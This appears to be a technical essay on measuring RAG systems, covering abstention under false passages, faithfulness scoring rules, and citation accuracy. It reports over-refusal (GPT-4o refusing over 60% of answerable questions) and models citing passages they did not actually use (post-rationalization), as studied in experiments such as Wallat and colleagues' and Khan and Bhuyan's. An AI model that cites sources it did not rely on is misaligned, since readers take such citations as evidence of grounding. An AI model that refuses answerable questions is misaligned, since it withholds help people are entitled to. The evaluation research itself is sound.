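Even when the retrieved passages hold enough to answer, a system can go wrong if one of them is false. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) put the same questions to three small models under different conditions. One condition removed the gold passages and left five related passages without the answer. Another replaced the right name, date or number in a gold passage with a false one and put that passage among four others without the answer. The prompt told the models to abstain if the context lacked enough information.

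When the passages lacked the answer, the models answered at most 1% of the questions. When the false passage was present, they answered 41.6% on average, and 63% of those answers repeated its false claim. Under Joren and colleagues' definition, the context with the false passage is sufficient, so the models did roughly what the prompt asked.

Setiawan also tried a check on correctness. The model answered again without passages, and the system abstained if a confident closed-book answer disagreed with the first one. This cut the share of misleading contexts that the system answered to 13.3%. But when the context held only gold passages, the share of questions answered fell from 79.3% to 33.4%. The check makes the system abstain when passages correct a confident mistake by the model, and correcting such mistakes is a large part of the reason for retrieval.

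When the retriever returns true and false passages together, as with P1 and P2, the system at least has a sign that something is wrong. Setiawan cites a 2025 estimate that about a quarter of contexts retrieved from the web contain conflicting information. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) treats a contradiction as a reason to refuse, as when a context gives a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million. Contradiction is one of six kinds of flaw that the paper introduces into answerable questions. The others are missing information, ambiguity, false premises, the wrong level of detail, and requests for opinions that the facts can't settle.

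Models earned credit only if they declined to answer and named the right kind of flaw, so the scores are stricter than a plain abstention rate. Of more than 30 models, Claude Sonnet 4 did best with a single document, at 73.0%. With several documents, DeepSeek-R1 did best, at 47.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 36.1%. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the cases it should have refused in the single-document test, but it also refused over 60% of the questions it could have answered.

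A system can reasonably respond to conflicting passages without refusing to answer. For the Alder and Birch question, a useful reply would give both of Alder's figures with their sources, say that Birch's total is missing, and explain that Birch sold a plant. This reply would fail a test in which only a refusal counts as correct, but it could get full marks if each part were scored separately.

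## How is faithfulness to several passages measured?

A sufficiency label describes only the context. A generator can still add unsupported claims when the context is sufficient, or stay within the context when it is insufficient, so testers also score the answer's faithfulness.

### The standard procedure

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, set out the procedure in three steps. A language model splits the answer into short statements. A grading model then reads the statements together with the whole context, explains its view of each one briefly and decides whether the context supports it. The last step is a division:

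faithfulness = supported claims / all claims in the answer

The toolkit's current documentation, Ragas' *Faithfulness*, still uses the same formula. In its example, the answer is that Einstein was born in Germany on 20 March 1879, while the context describes him as German-born but gives the date as 14 March. The context supports one of the two statements, so the score is 1/2.

In the Alder and Birch example, the context supports a1 (Alder cut $70m) and a4 (Birch sold a plant) but not a2 (Birch cut $50m) or a3 (Alder cut more), so faithfulness is 2/4. Claim precision was also 2/4, but it counts a2, which is true, instead of a1, which is false.

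Es and colleagues tried the procedure on 50 questions about recent Wikipedia pages, with GPT-3.5 as the grading model. ChatGPT answered each question once with the page and once without it, and two people judged which answer was more faithful. Ragas picked the same answer as the people 95% of the time, compared with 72% when the grading model scored each answer from 0 to 10. The answers in these pairs are fairly easy to tell apart, and Ispas and colleagues list 96% for a measure that only counts the words an answer shares with its source. They present the 95% and 96% as upper bounds, which count a tie between the two answers as a success.

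### The size and wording of the claims

Like claim precision, faithfulness depends on how finely the language model splits the answer. The table shows the same Alder and Birch answer split in four ways.

| Way of splitting | Claims | Supported | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole answer as one claim | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a1 and a3 merged into "Alder cut its debt more, by $70m" | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
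| a1 to a4 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Each cut separated from its amount, and the plant sale from its purpose | 7 | 5 | 0.71 |

Splitting answers into smaller claims raises the score here because background facts become separate claims. P4 supports "Birch cut its debt", for example, but not the amount. For the same reason, a generator that pads its answers with obvious facts from the passages will look more faithful. A comparison of two systems is fair only if the same model splits both systems' answers with the same prompt.

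A claim also has to make sense by itself. Suppose an answer reads, "Alder cut its debt by $30m. It sold a plant to pay for this." The second sentence is wrong, because Birch sold the plant. If the claim keeps the pronoun, the checker may accept it because P4 mentions a company that sold a plant, and the score would be 2/2. If "Alder" replaces "it", no passage supports the claim and the score drops to 1/2.

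Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had GPT-4o rewrite each claim so that it stood alone. They then used a second prompt to locate the words in the answer that the claim came from, which makes it possible to check the rewriting for errors. For example, a model that replaced "it" with "Birch" would have corrected the answer before anyone graded it.

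### Claims that rest on more than one passage

A checker can compare a claim with several passages one at a time or all together. Many checkers are entailment models, also called natural language inference (NLI) models. Given a text and a claim, such a model returns the probabilities that the text entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither. E(c | P) denotes the probability that passage P entails claim c.

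The first rule keeps the best match among the k passages:

best passage(c) = max [E(c | P1), E(c | P2), …, E(c | Pk)]

The LiveRAG challenge used a rule of this kind. The checker reads only a short text each time, and the result identifies a supporting passage. Showing that the generator took the claim from that passage needs a different test. The rule fails on comparisons. Even if the retriever had also returned P5, an answer that correctly stated g3 (Birch cut more) would lose a point for it, because g3 needs P1 and P5 together.

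The second rule joins the passages into one text, as Ragas does:

joined(c) = E(c | P1 + P2 + … + Pk)

It can handle g3 if the checker can combine facts. *Hierarchical Evidence Set Modeling for Automated Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) compared a version of a fact-checking model that handled pieces of evidence separately with one that combined them. The first did better on claims that a single sentence could settle, and the second on claims that needed several. Both models are old, but the result matches the two formulas' predictions.

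*Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (2024) adds source sentences to the evidence step by step and tests whether the evidence so far entails the claim. This keeps the evidence short while still allowing several sentences to support a claim together. Choosing which sentences to add is hard, because a sentence that supplies half of a comparison may look unimportant by itself.

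*Multi-Review Fusion-in-Context* (2024) joined all the source extracts but tested one sentence of the answer at a time and averaged the results, which worked better than testing the whole answer at once. Averaging lets supported sentences make up for unsupported ones. *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* (2022) describes a stricter option, which scores the answer by its weakest part. The Alder and Birch answer would then get 0 instead of 2/4. This suits a reader who will act on any sentence in the answer, but it can't distinguish an answer with one unsupported detail from one that is entirely invented.

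### Passages that contradict each other

P1 gives Alder's cut as $30m and P2 gives it as $70m. The best-passage rule accepts both figures, since a passage supports each one. The result under the joined rule is unclear. In formal logic, contradictory premises entail every claim, so the definition of entailment doesn't help. A grading model may accept a1 because P2 supports it, or reject it because P1 contradicts it. The wording of the Ragas prompt, "are supported by the information present in the context", allows either reading.

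One remedy is to count contradiction as well as support. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) finds the piece of the source that most strongly supports a claim and, separately, the piece that most strongly contradicts it. With D(c | P) for the probability that P contradicts c, the score is:

net support(c) = max E(c | P) − max D(c | P)

Suppose P2 supports a1 with probability 0.95 and P1 contradicts it with probability 0.95. The net support is 0, which seems right for a false claim, but the true figure, $30m, also gets 0 because P2 contradicts it as strongly as P1 supports it. The method gives an answer the worst possible score if any of its claims has a net support of 0 or less, so an answer that correctly reported $30m would get that score.

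Another remedy gives more weight to passages that the retriever ranked highly. If wᵢ is the relevance score of passage Pᵢ, then:

weighted support(c) = w₁E(c | P1) + … + wₖE(c | Pk)

weighted contradiction(c) = w₁D(c | P1) + … + wₖD(c | Pk)

*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) tested three rules for combining evidence on 166 scientific claims, each with five retrieved sentences. Weighting the evidence scored 0.724 on macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for supported and contradicted claims. Comparing the strongest support with the strongest contradiction scored 0.645, and using only the top sentence scored 0.571. The researchers chose each rule's decision threshold on the same 166 claims, so all three scores are somewhat optimistic.

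With the retriever scores assumed earlier (0.9 for P1 and 0.8 for P2) and every probability rounded to 0 or 1, a1 has a support of 0.8 and a contradiction of 0.9. The rule rejects a1 and accepts the true $30m. It would have accepted the false figure if the retriever had ranked the news item above the annual report.

The next table shows each rule applied to two pairs of opposite claims, again supposing the retriever returned all five passages and scored P1 above P2.

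| Rule | a1: Alder cut $70m (false) | g1: Alder cut $30m (true) | a3: Alder cut more (false) | g3: Birch cut more (true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single passage | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Joined, any support is enough | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Joined, any contradiction is fatal | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Net support, passage by passage | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
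| Weighted by retriever score | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |

No rule accepts both true claims and rejects both false ones. In the second row, P2 and P5 together support a3, while P1 and P5 support its opposite. A grading model that read all the passages and was told to prefer annual reports to news items would get every column right. But it would then be judging which source to believe, and that is closer to measuring correctness than faithfulness.

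A tester can also look for conflicts before grading any answers. *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* searches a group of documents for claims that the others dispute. For each claim, it finds the most contradictory match in each document and averages the contradiction scores of these matches. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of documents, which is manageable for the handful of passages in a context. The tester can then require an answer to report the disagreement. The claim "The sources give $30m and $70m" needs both P1 and P2, so the tester has to check it against the joined passages.

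### Long contexts

Checking an answer against all the passages at once gets harder as the context grows. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, note that specialised classifiers either accept only short texts or can't do the reasoning that some checks require. Splitting the context into pieces solves the length problem but separates facts that need to be read together.

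*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* therefore compares each claim with the whole source and with its halves, quarters, eighths and sixteenths. Relevant evidence should stand out in at least one of these overlapping pieces, but there can be up to 31 of them. Checking the four Alder and Birch claims would take up to 124 comparisons, whereas Ragas can send all four claims in one prompt.

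Taking the maximum over many pieces also raises the chance of a false match. If a checker wrongly finds support in 2% of pieces and its errors are independent, an unsupported claim has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18% chance of passing over ten pieces and a 47% chance over 31. Overlapping pieces share many of their errors, so the real figure for 31 would be lower, but this kind of checker will still pass more unsupported claims as contexts get longer.

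### Kinds of checker

Entailment models take little compute but were built for short texts, so the rules above matter especially for them. Small detectors are classifiers trained on examples of faithful and unfaithful text. The best known is probably Vectara's HHEM (Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model), which returns the probability that a response is consistent with its source. Given the source "I am in the United States" and the response "I am in California", it returns 0.3. Ragas offers an open version of HHEM as a replacement for the grading model in its second step. MiniCheck, another small detector, judges whether a document supports a claim, and LettuceDetect marks the unsupported words in an answer.

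A grading model with a rubric is slower and costs more than a detector, but it can read longer texts and do some arithmetic, and a tester can change its instructions without retraining. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana, 2025) compared the two kinds on six sets of answers that already had correctness labels. The detectors were HHEM and two larger language models fine-tuned for grading, Prometheus and Lynx. GPT-4o-mini served as a plain grading model and also powered TLM, a system from the company Cleanlab that combines a model's own grading with its output probabilities and its consistency over repeated answers.

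Results varied widely by subject. Prometheus and TLM caught wrong answers to biomedical questions very well. On questions that involve counting and sorting, only TLM and the plain grading model were of much use, and no method did very well on simplified explanations of complicated subjects. Adding the question to the source text improved HHEM's results. Cleanlab hosts the benchmark's code, so TLM's strong results need independent confirmation. The labels record whether answers were correct, not whether the context supported them. Sardana warns that detectors trained on one generation of models may miss the kinds of errors later models make.

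Uncertainty methods use the generator's own probabilities. Fadeeva and colleagues designed one called FRANQ, which appeared in the *Findings* of the ACL conference in July 2026. It estimates whether a claim is true, and uses faithfulness only as a step towards that:

FRANQ(c) = F(c) × T₁(c) + (1 − F(c)) × T₂(c)

F is the probability that the passages entail the claim, as estimated by AlignScore, a small trained model. T₁ is the estimated probability that the claim is true if it is faithful, and T₂ is the estimated probability that it is true if it is unfaithful. For long answers, T₁ is based on the probability that the generator assigned to the claim's words with the passages in the prompt. T₂ is based on the probability of the same words without the passages, which reflects the generator's parametric knowledge. A function fitted to a few hundred labelled claims converts these raw probabilities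 into T₁ and T₂.

Suppose a1 has F = 0.9, T₁ = 0.8 and T₂ = 0.2, and a2 has F = 0.1, T₁ = 0.7 and T₂ = 0.6. FRANQ gives 0.74 to the false a1 and 0.61 to the true a2. The score for a1 is higher because a passage supports it and the generator was confident after reading that passage.

Fadeeva and colleagues tested this situation by having GPT-4o plant false facts in half of the retrieved passages. AlignScore alone was then no better than chance at choosing which answers to reject. The closed-book probability worked best as T₁, and in the example it would lower a1 to 0.2. But using it also lowers the score of a true fact that the generator never learned, which is the same problem Setiawan's closed-book check had.

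With ordinary passages, FRANQ's advantage was small. When detecting false short answers by Llama 3B, its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.631, compared with 0.629 for a general uncertainty method that ignores faithfulness and 0.415 for AlignScore. The models had at most 12 billion parameters. FRANQ also needs token probabilities from the generator, so it doesn't suit many commercial services.

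### Labelled corpora and leaderboards

Training or testing a detector requires answers in which people have marked the errors. The most widely used collection is RAGTruth, which Niu and colleagues released in 2024. Its annotators marked the exact hallucinated words in generated answers and labeled whether they conflict with the passages or have no basis in them. According to Fadeeva and colleagues, RAGTruth treats true statements as errors if the passages don't support them. A detector trained on it therefore learns to judge faithfulness, and marks a2 as a hallucination although the figure is right.

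Google's FACTS Grounding leaderboard ranks models on a similar idea of faithfulness. Jacovi and colleagues collected 1,719 requests, each with a source of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to use only that source. A reply fails if it makes even one unsupported claim or avoids the request. The set excludes tasks that need mathematical or logical reasoning, so it hardly tests comparisons like g3.

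The prompt had a large effect on the graders. When GPT-4o gave one verdict on a whole reply, it passed 94% of the replies that people had judged ungrounded. With a prompt that required structured output, it passed 32% of them, but it wrongly failed 17% of the grounded replies, up from 1%. The first prompt was still more accurate overall, at 84.7% against 80.5%, because most replies in the test were grounded. A grader that passed every reply would have been just as accurate.

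Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, replaced the graders with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested them on 320 replies. The published precision and recall figures imply that 68 of these were ungrounded. GPT-5 caught 46 of them and Gemini caught 33. GPT-5 also wrongly marked 69 of the 252 grounded replies as ungrounded, and Gemini 42. If the graders make errors at the same rates on the leaderboard, a model that never made an unsupported claim would score about 78%.

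In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the top score, 74.2%, not far below that ceiling. GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%, Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1% and GPT-5.1 50.0%. Newer models did not reliably do better, since Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points lower than GPT-5.

Vectara runs a separate leaderboard, which measures how often a model's summary of an article contains something the article doesn't support. Vectara has replaced the original articles with a larger and harder set. According to DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, the new set has over 7,700 articles of 50 to 24,000 words, and the public version of HHEM may behave differently from the version used for scoring. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026) reproduces May 2026 rates of 9.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12.0% for the larger Claude Opus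 4.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 are newer than any model on the FACTS list. Each summary has only one source, so the rates are weak evidence of how faithful models are when an answer combines several passages.

A second Vectara leaderboard replaces HHEM with a grading model, FaithJudge, which *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) explains. FaithJudge is given examples of hallucinations that people marked in other models' answers about the same article, which show where models tend to go wrong on that text. This works only for articles with such labels, so it can't monitor a live system. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports hallucination rates for 12 models, from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5 72B. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed about 30% of the FACTS requests. The two tests use different tasks, texts and graders, and FACTS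 also fails evasive replies, so a hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

Rates in actual use may be higher still. *K-FinHallu* (2026) reports a field test of a deployed financial assistant in which human assessors flagged 960 of 2,265 replies as errors of some kind. Domain experts examined 434 of these and confirmed hallucinations in 224. Applying that share to all 960 gives a hallucination rate of about 21.9% across all replies. This estimate assumes that the 434 were typical of the flagged replies and that the unflagged replies contained no hallucinations.

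### What the score misses

Faithfulness measures only what the answer contains, so omissions don't lower the score. If the system had replied only that Birch sold a plant, it would have scored 1/1 while ignoring most of the question. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user asking for the main reasons why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The reply, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue," is fully grounded but useless. To catch such cases, FACTS separately checks whether the reply addresses the request. Claim recall would also catch them where a gold answer exists.

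Under the best-passage rule, an answer that only quotes the passages also scores 100%, even if it pastes in P1 to P4 and so gives two different figures for Alder's cut.

A faithfulness score can miss a claim copied from the wrong passage. In *Automated Call for Action*, Jurkevicius and Hsu (2026) built a system that reports on pollution incidents at two Dutch coke plants and cites the permit conditions that apply. The two plants have similar conditions, and with a retriever that combined keyword and vector search, 58.1% of the 74 reports cited a condition that belonged to the other plant. These reports can still count as faithful because the condition was in their context. A simple rule that labelled each condition by plant revealed the problem, and reranking with those labels reduced the rate to 0%.

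The score can also mark down good answers. On financial questions, *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) used the same tools to measure the faithfulness of model answers and of the test sets' own gold answers. The models scored 0.82 to 0.90, which was 0.14 to 0.21 higher than the gold answers. The researchers conclude that the gold answers contain more hallucinations. But it's also possible that experts writing gold answers add calculations or background that the passages don't state, and the grader counts these as unsupported.

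Mohammadi found this kind of strictness when he scored 20 replies with Ragas. Every reply scored below 1, including the five he had judged clean by hand, and no cut-off separated the clean replies from the others. Ragas counted advice, arithmetic on figures in the source, and the sentence "I don't have that information" as unsupported. In the Alder and Birch case, a system with all five passages could correctly state that Birch cut $20m more than Alder, but it might lose a point because no passage contains the number 20.

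Refusals are hard to score even when the grader doesn't count them as claims, because a reply with no claims has a faithfulness of 0/0. The tester has to choose a value, and the choice can decide which system looks better. Suppose a system answers six of ten questions with an average faithfulness of 0.80 and declines the other four. Its average over all ten is 0.48 if each refusal scores 0, and 0.88 if each scores 1.

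| Treatment of the four abstentions | Average faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Count each as 0 | 0.48 |
| Leave them out | 0.80 |
| Count each as 1 | 0.88 |

Counting replies that amount to "I don't know" as 1 rewards a system for never answering, and leaving them out hides how often it declines. *MTRAG* (2025), a test set of conversations with several turns, uses a grading model to detect these replies, with over 97% accuracy. They score 1 if the question can't be answered from the passages and 0 if it can. A reply that tries to answer an unanswerable question scores 0, and only the remaining replies get the usual faithfulness score. Someone must label in advance which questions are answerable, so the method works in a test set but not directly on a live system.

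## Are the citations right, and did the model use the passages it cites?

Many systems attach citations to their answers so that a reader can check a sentence by opening one passage instead of the whole context. The cited passage may not support the sentence, or a sentence that needs a citation may lack one. The passage may also support the sentence even though the generator took the claim from somewhere else, usually its parametric knowledge. This last failure is harder to see because the answer looks exactly like a properly sourced one.

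Suppose the Alder and Birch answer had cited its passages like this:

| Claim | Passages cited | Do they support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| a1: Alder cut $70m | P2 | Yes, though the claim is false |
| a2: Birch cut $50m | P4 | No, P4 gives no amount |
| a3: Alder cut more | P2 and P4 | No |
| a4: Birch sold a plant | P4 | Yes |

The $50m figure in a2 is right, but no retrieved passage contains it, so any citation for it would be wrong. A citation to P4 would look plausible because P4 is about Birch's debt, and a reader who doesn't open it will assume that it contains the figure.

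### The "according to" test

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed the Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) standard in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A sentence s meets it if a reader would agree with the statement "According to P, s", where P is the set of source passages that the system supplies with the sentence. P doesn't have to be true, so a1 passes with P2. The reader may also combine passages, so if the retriever had found P5, "Birch cut its debt more" would pass with P1 and P5 together.

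As in faithfulness scoring, raters first have to work out what the pronouns refer to. In one example, the system replies "he was 25 years old" to a question about George Harrison's first solo album, and raters judge the full statement, that Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" was released. If they can't work out what a sentence means, it fails, whatever the source contains.

Human raters therefore work in two stages. They first read the answer without the source and decide whether they understand it, because raters who can see the source tend to use it to fill gaps in the answer. They then check whether the source supports everything in the answer. The second score covers only answers that passed the first stage, so it can make a weak system look better than it is. A small language model with no training for the task scored 82.6% in the second stage, but raters had understood only 43%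 of its replies, so about 36% of all its replies passed both stages.

Some cases still require judgement. For example, a source may give the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the answer may say that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the rater has to know that these three films make up the trilogy. Rashkin and colleagues had five people rate each answer and used the majority verdict.

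### Citation recall and precision

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated a similar check in a benchmark called ALCE. It has 1,000 questions from each of three sets: ASQA (ambiguous factual questions), QAMPARI (questions with a list of answers) and ELI5 (requests for explanations, taken from Reddit). The system answers from 100-word passages and cites passages for each sentence. An entailment model then does the checking. If C is the set of passages cited for sentence s, the two measures are:

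- **Citation recall** is 1 for a sentence if C is not empty and the passages in C, joined into one text, entail s. Otherwise it is 0. The score is the average over all sentences.
- **Citation precision** is 1 for a citation if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0. The score is the average over all citations. A citation is irrelevant if its passage alone does not entail s and the rest of C still does.

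Suppose the retriever had also returned P5, and the answer stated that Birch cut its debt more, citing P1, P3 and P5. The three passages together entail that sentence, so its citation recall is 1.

| Citation | Entails the sentence alone? | Do the other two entail it? | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | No | No | 1 |
| P3 | No | Yes | 0 |
| P5 | No | No | 1 |

Precision is 2/3 because P3 adds no support, which judging the passages only together would have missed. If two passages each entail the sentence, both count as correct citations. Gao and colleagues chose this because careful writers often cite more than one source for an important claim.

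The original answer, cited as in the first table, has a recall of 2/4 and a precision of 2/5. Without the citation on a2, recall would stay the same and precision would rise to 2/4. That seems right, since no citation for a2 could have been correct.

The measure is too strict about partial support. Take the sentence "Birch cut its debt by $50m and sold a plant to pay for it", with citations to P4 and to an article that contains both facts. The article entails the sentence and P4 alone does not, so the measure counts P4 as irrelevant even though it supports half of the sentence. Human raters in the study gave such citations credit. Their agreement with the automatic scores, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision.

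Optimising for the automatic score also inflates it. When a system generated four answers and kept the one with the highest automatic recall, that recall rose from 75.3 to 83.9 on ASQA, while human-judged recall rose only from 74.7 to 79.3, about half as much. As with faithfulness, a system that only copies the top passage and cites it gets nearly perfect citation scores, so these need to be reported with a correctness score.

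With five passages per question, ChatGPT's citation recall in 2023 was 73.6% on ASQA, 51.1% on ELI5 and 20.5% on QAMPARI. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reported recall of 61.4% and precision of 58.1% on ALCE for Llama 3.1 70B.

### Citations added after the fact

Gao and colleagues also had ChatGPT answer without any passages, then attached the best-matching retrieved passage to each sentence. On ASQA, these answers contained nearly as many of the gold facts as answers written with the passages (38.3% against 40.4%), but citation recall fell to 26.7%. The sentences were often correct without resembling any retrieved passage, so the measure penalized citations added afterward.

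A model does not always use the passages it cites. In *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a much smaller model added new citations to answers by Llama 3.1 70B after Llama's own citations had been removed. The small model could not know which passages Llama had used, yet its citations scored 59.8 F1 on ALCE, against 59.7 for Llama's own. A good ALCE score is therefore evidence that the cited passages support the answer, but very little evidence that the model used them.

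In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a model used a passage should be tested separately from whether the passage supports the claim. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model can answer "Berlin" from memory, then look for a passage that contains the word and cite it, which they call post-rationalization. Under their definition, a citation is faithful only if the passage is in the context, supports the claim and had a causal effect on it. This "citation faithfulness" differs from the faithfulness score, which doesn't measure where a claim came from. They suggest that a model answering from memory should leave out the citation or name "model memory" as the source.

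A citation meets the AIS standard if the cited passage supports the claim, whether or not the model used that passage to produce the answer. But many readers never open the passage and take the citation as a sign that the answer is based on a source they trust. A model that chooses citations by matching words will sometimes cite a passage that only mentions the right name, and those readers won't notice.

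Wallat and colleagues looked for this habit in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. The model used five documents to answer each Natural Questions item. They then copied a cited phrase from the answer, typically about four tokens long, to the end of another document and ran the question again. In one case they added "Carl Weathers", the actor who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, to a text about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the model cited that text for the actor's role.

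| Document that received the phrase | Cited for the same phrase afterwards |
|---|---|
| Random document from another question | 116 of 936 (12%) |
| Judged relevant by the model but not cited | 273 of 476 (57%) |
| Cited for a different statement | 290 of 525 (55%) |

They left out the 30 to 37% of runs in which the phrase was missing from the new answer. To check that the added phrase didn't supply the claim itself, they reran the cases where the model had cited the altered document, giving it only that document. The model gave the original statement in only 14 to 21% of these reruns. But it did so in only 30 to 43% when given the documents it had originally cited, so its answers were unstable even without the altered document.

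The experiment doesn't support the paper's conclusion that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. The figure comes from one model, which cited 57% of one kind of altered document on one set of questions. In the *Rocky* case, the model kept its two original citations and added the Nixon text as a third. The extra citation is plainly bad, but it doesn't show that the model had ignored the other two documents.

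Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a stricter version in September 2026 on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. They allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite a new passage only by dropping the old one. In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article was still in the context.

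Adding four words to a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited moved the citation there for 14.0% of sentences on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID (another set based on Wikipedia), and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The one-citation rule is probably one reason these rates are so far below 57%.

Khan and Bhuyan also asked how often the model would cite the same passage without the four added words. Removing them restores the original prompt, so the model repeats its original answer. It therefore never cites a passage it originally left uncited, but always cites one it had already cited for another sentence, if the tester counts citations anywhere in the answer. The raw rates of 79 to 90% for those already-cited passages were therefore uninformative. Counting only citations on the sentence being tested gave 11 to 20%. Wallat and colleagues describe checking the same statement,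 so this flaw doesn't obviously explain their 55%.

Khan and Bhuyan concede that a model told to answer from the passages might cite the altered one because it is following that instruction and the passage now contains the words. They have not checked by hand how often this explanation holds. It is hard to apply to the Ledger case, where the four added words don't name the film.

Khan and Bhuyan found no improvement in three search agents that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. Two showed no reliable difference from the original model, and the third, R-Search, was 3.0 points worse on RAGTruth. The experiment could have detected a change of about seven points, but it gave the agents fixed passages, whereas they had been trained to search.

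### Testing whether a passage was used

Moving a phrase shows that a citation is unreliable, but not which passage an answer came from. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the sources that support a statement from the sources that caused the model to generate it. If a generator misread P1 and reported Alder's cut as $300m, P1 would have caused the claim, but no source would support it.

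The simplest way to test whether a passage caused a statement in the answer is to delete the passage and run the question again. Comparing the wording of the two answers is unreliable because answers are unstable. A better test keeps the original statement and measures how much its probability falls when the passage is deleted. If the probability of "$50m" in a2 hardly changes whichever passage the tester deletes, the figure probably came from outside the context.

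The deletion test fails when two passages contain the same fact. Suppose the retriever had returned both P5 and a newspaper article, P6, that repeats Birch's $50m. If the probability of the figure is 95% with either or both passages and 10% with neither, deleting one passage changes nothing, so the test marks both as unused. The generator's memory can have the same effect. A model that learned the figure in training may still produce it after both passages are deleted, even if it read the figure from P5 the first time. A large drop in probability is therefore good evidence that the model used a passage, but no drop is only weak evidence that it didn't.

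Replacing the fact in a passage helps separate use of the passage from recall of training data. If the tester changes P5 to "$80m" and the answer changes to $80m, the new figure almost certainly didn't come from training. Setiawan's false passages worked this way. But a generator that learned the true figure in training may not repeat $80m if it is implausible, even if it relied on P5 when the two agreed. And if P6 still gives $50m, an unchanged answer doesn't show that the generator ignored P5, because the passages conflict. The tester has to change every copy and choose a believable value.

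Like RAG-E, ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed, deletes passages in many combinations, but it fits a formula to the results instead of estimating Shapley values:

1. Split the context into sources, usually single sentences.
2. Draw random subsets in which each source has an even chance of staying, and record the probability p of the original statement for each subset.
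3. Convert each p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit.
4. Fit a formula that predicts the log-odds by adding up one weight for each source present. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to zero. The weights are the scores.

Usually only a few sentences matter, so the method needs few runs. One example used 32 runs for a context of 98 sentences, while deleting one sentence at a time would take 98 runs. On three tasks with two small models, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 mini, scores from 32 runs predicted the effect of deletions at least as well as scores from one-at-a-time deletion, the models' attention weights and text similarity.

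For the two passages with Birch's figure, the log-odds are 2.94 if at least one is present and −2.20 if both are missing. Ignoring the slight shrinkage from LASSO, the best-fitting formula gives each passage a weight of 2.57, so both get credit. But the formula adds the passages' effects together, which doesn't fit this case. It predicts a probability of 84% with one passage and 29% with neither, when the true values are 95% and 10%. The weights therefore don't measure the effect of losing one passage, which is zero when the other remains.

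The method can also go wrong when one claim builds on another, because it holds the earlier part of the answer fixed while it scores a statement. Before a3 (Alder cut more), the answer already gives $70m for Alder and $50m for Birch. Since a3 follows from those figures, it would stay likely without P2, even though the $70m that made it wrong came from P2. Scoring the whole answer at once avoids this but no longer gives each claim its own score.

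Both probability tests need the generator's output probabilities, but replacement needs only its answers. Where the scores are available, they can help catch errors. Cohen-Wang and colleagues showed Llama 3 8B only the highest-scoring sources for its own answer and asked whether the answer followed from them. The model's judgements predicted correctness better than those it made from the full context.

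### Citation accuracy in deployed systems

So far, most measurements on real products have tested whether citations support the claims they are attached to. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and sent 1,000 of the prompts directly to the same companies' models. Grading models split the replies into claims and looked for support for each claim, first in the citation right after it, then in the reply's other citations, then in pages that the search had returned but the reply did not cite.

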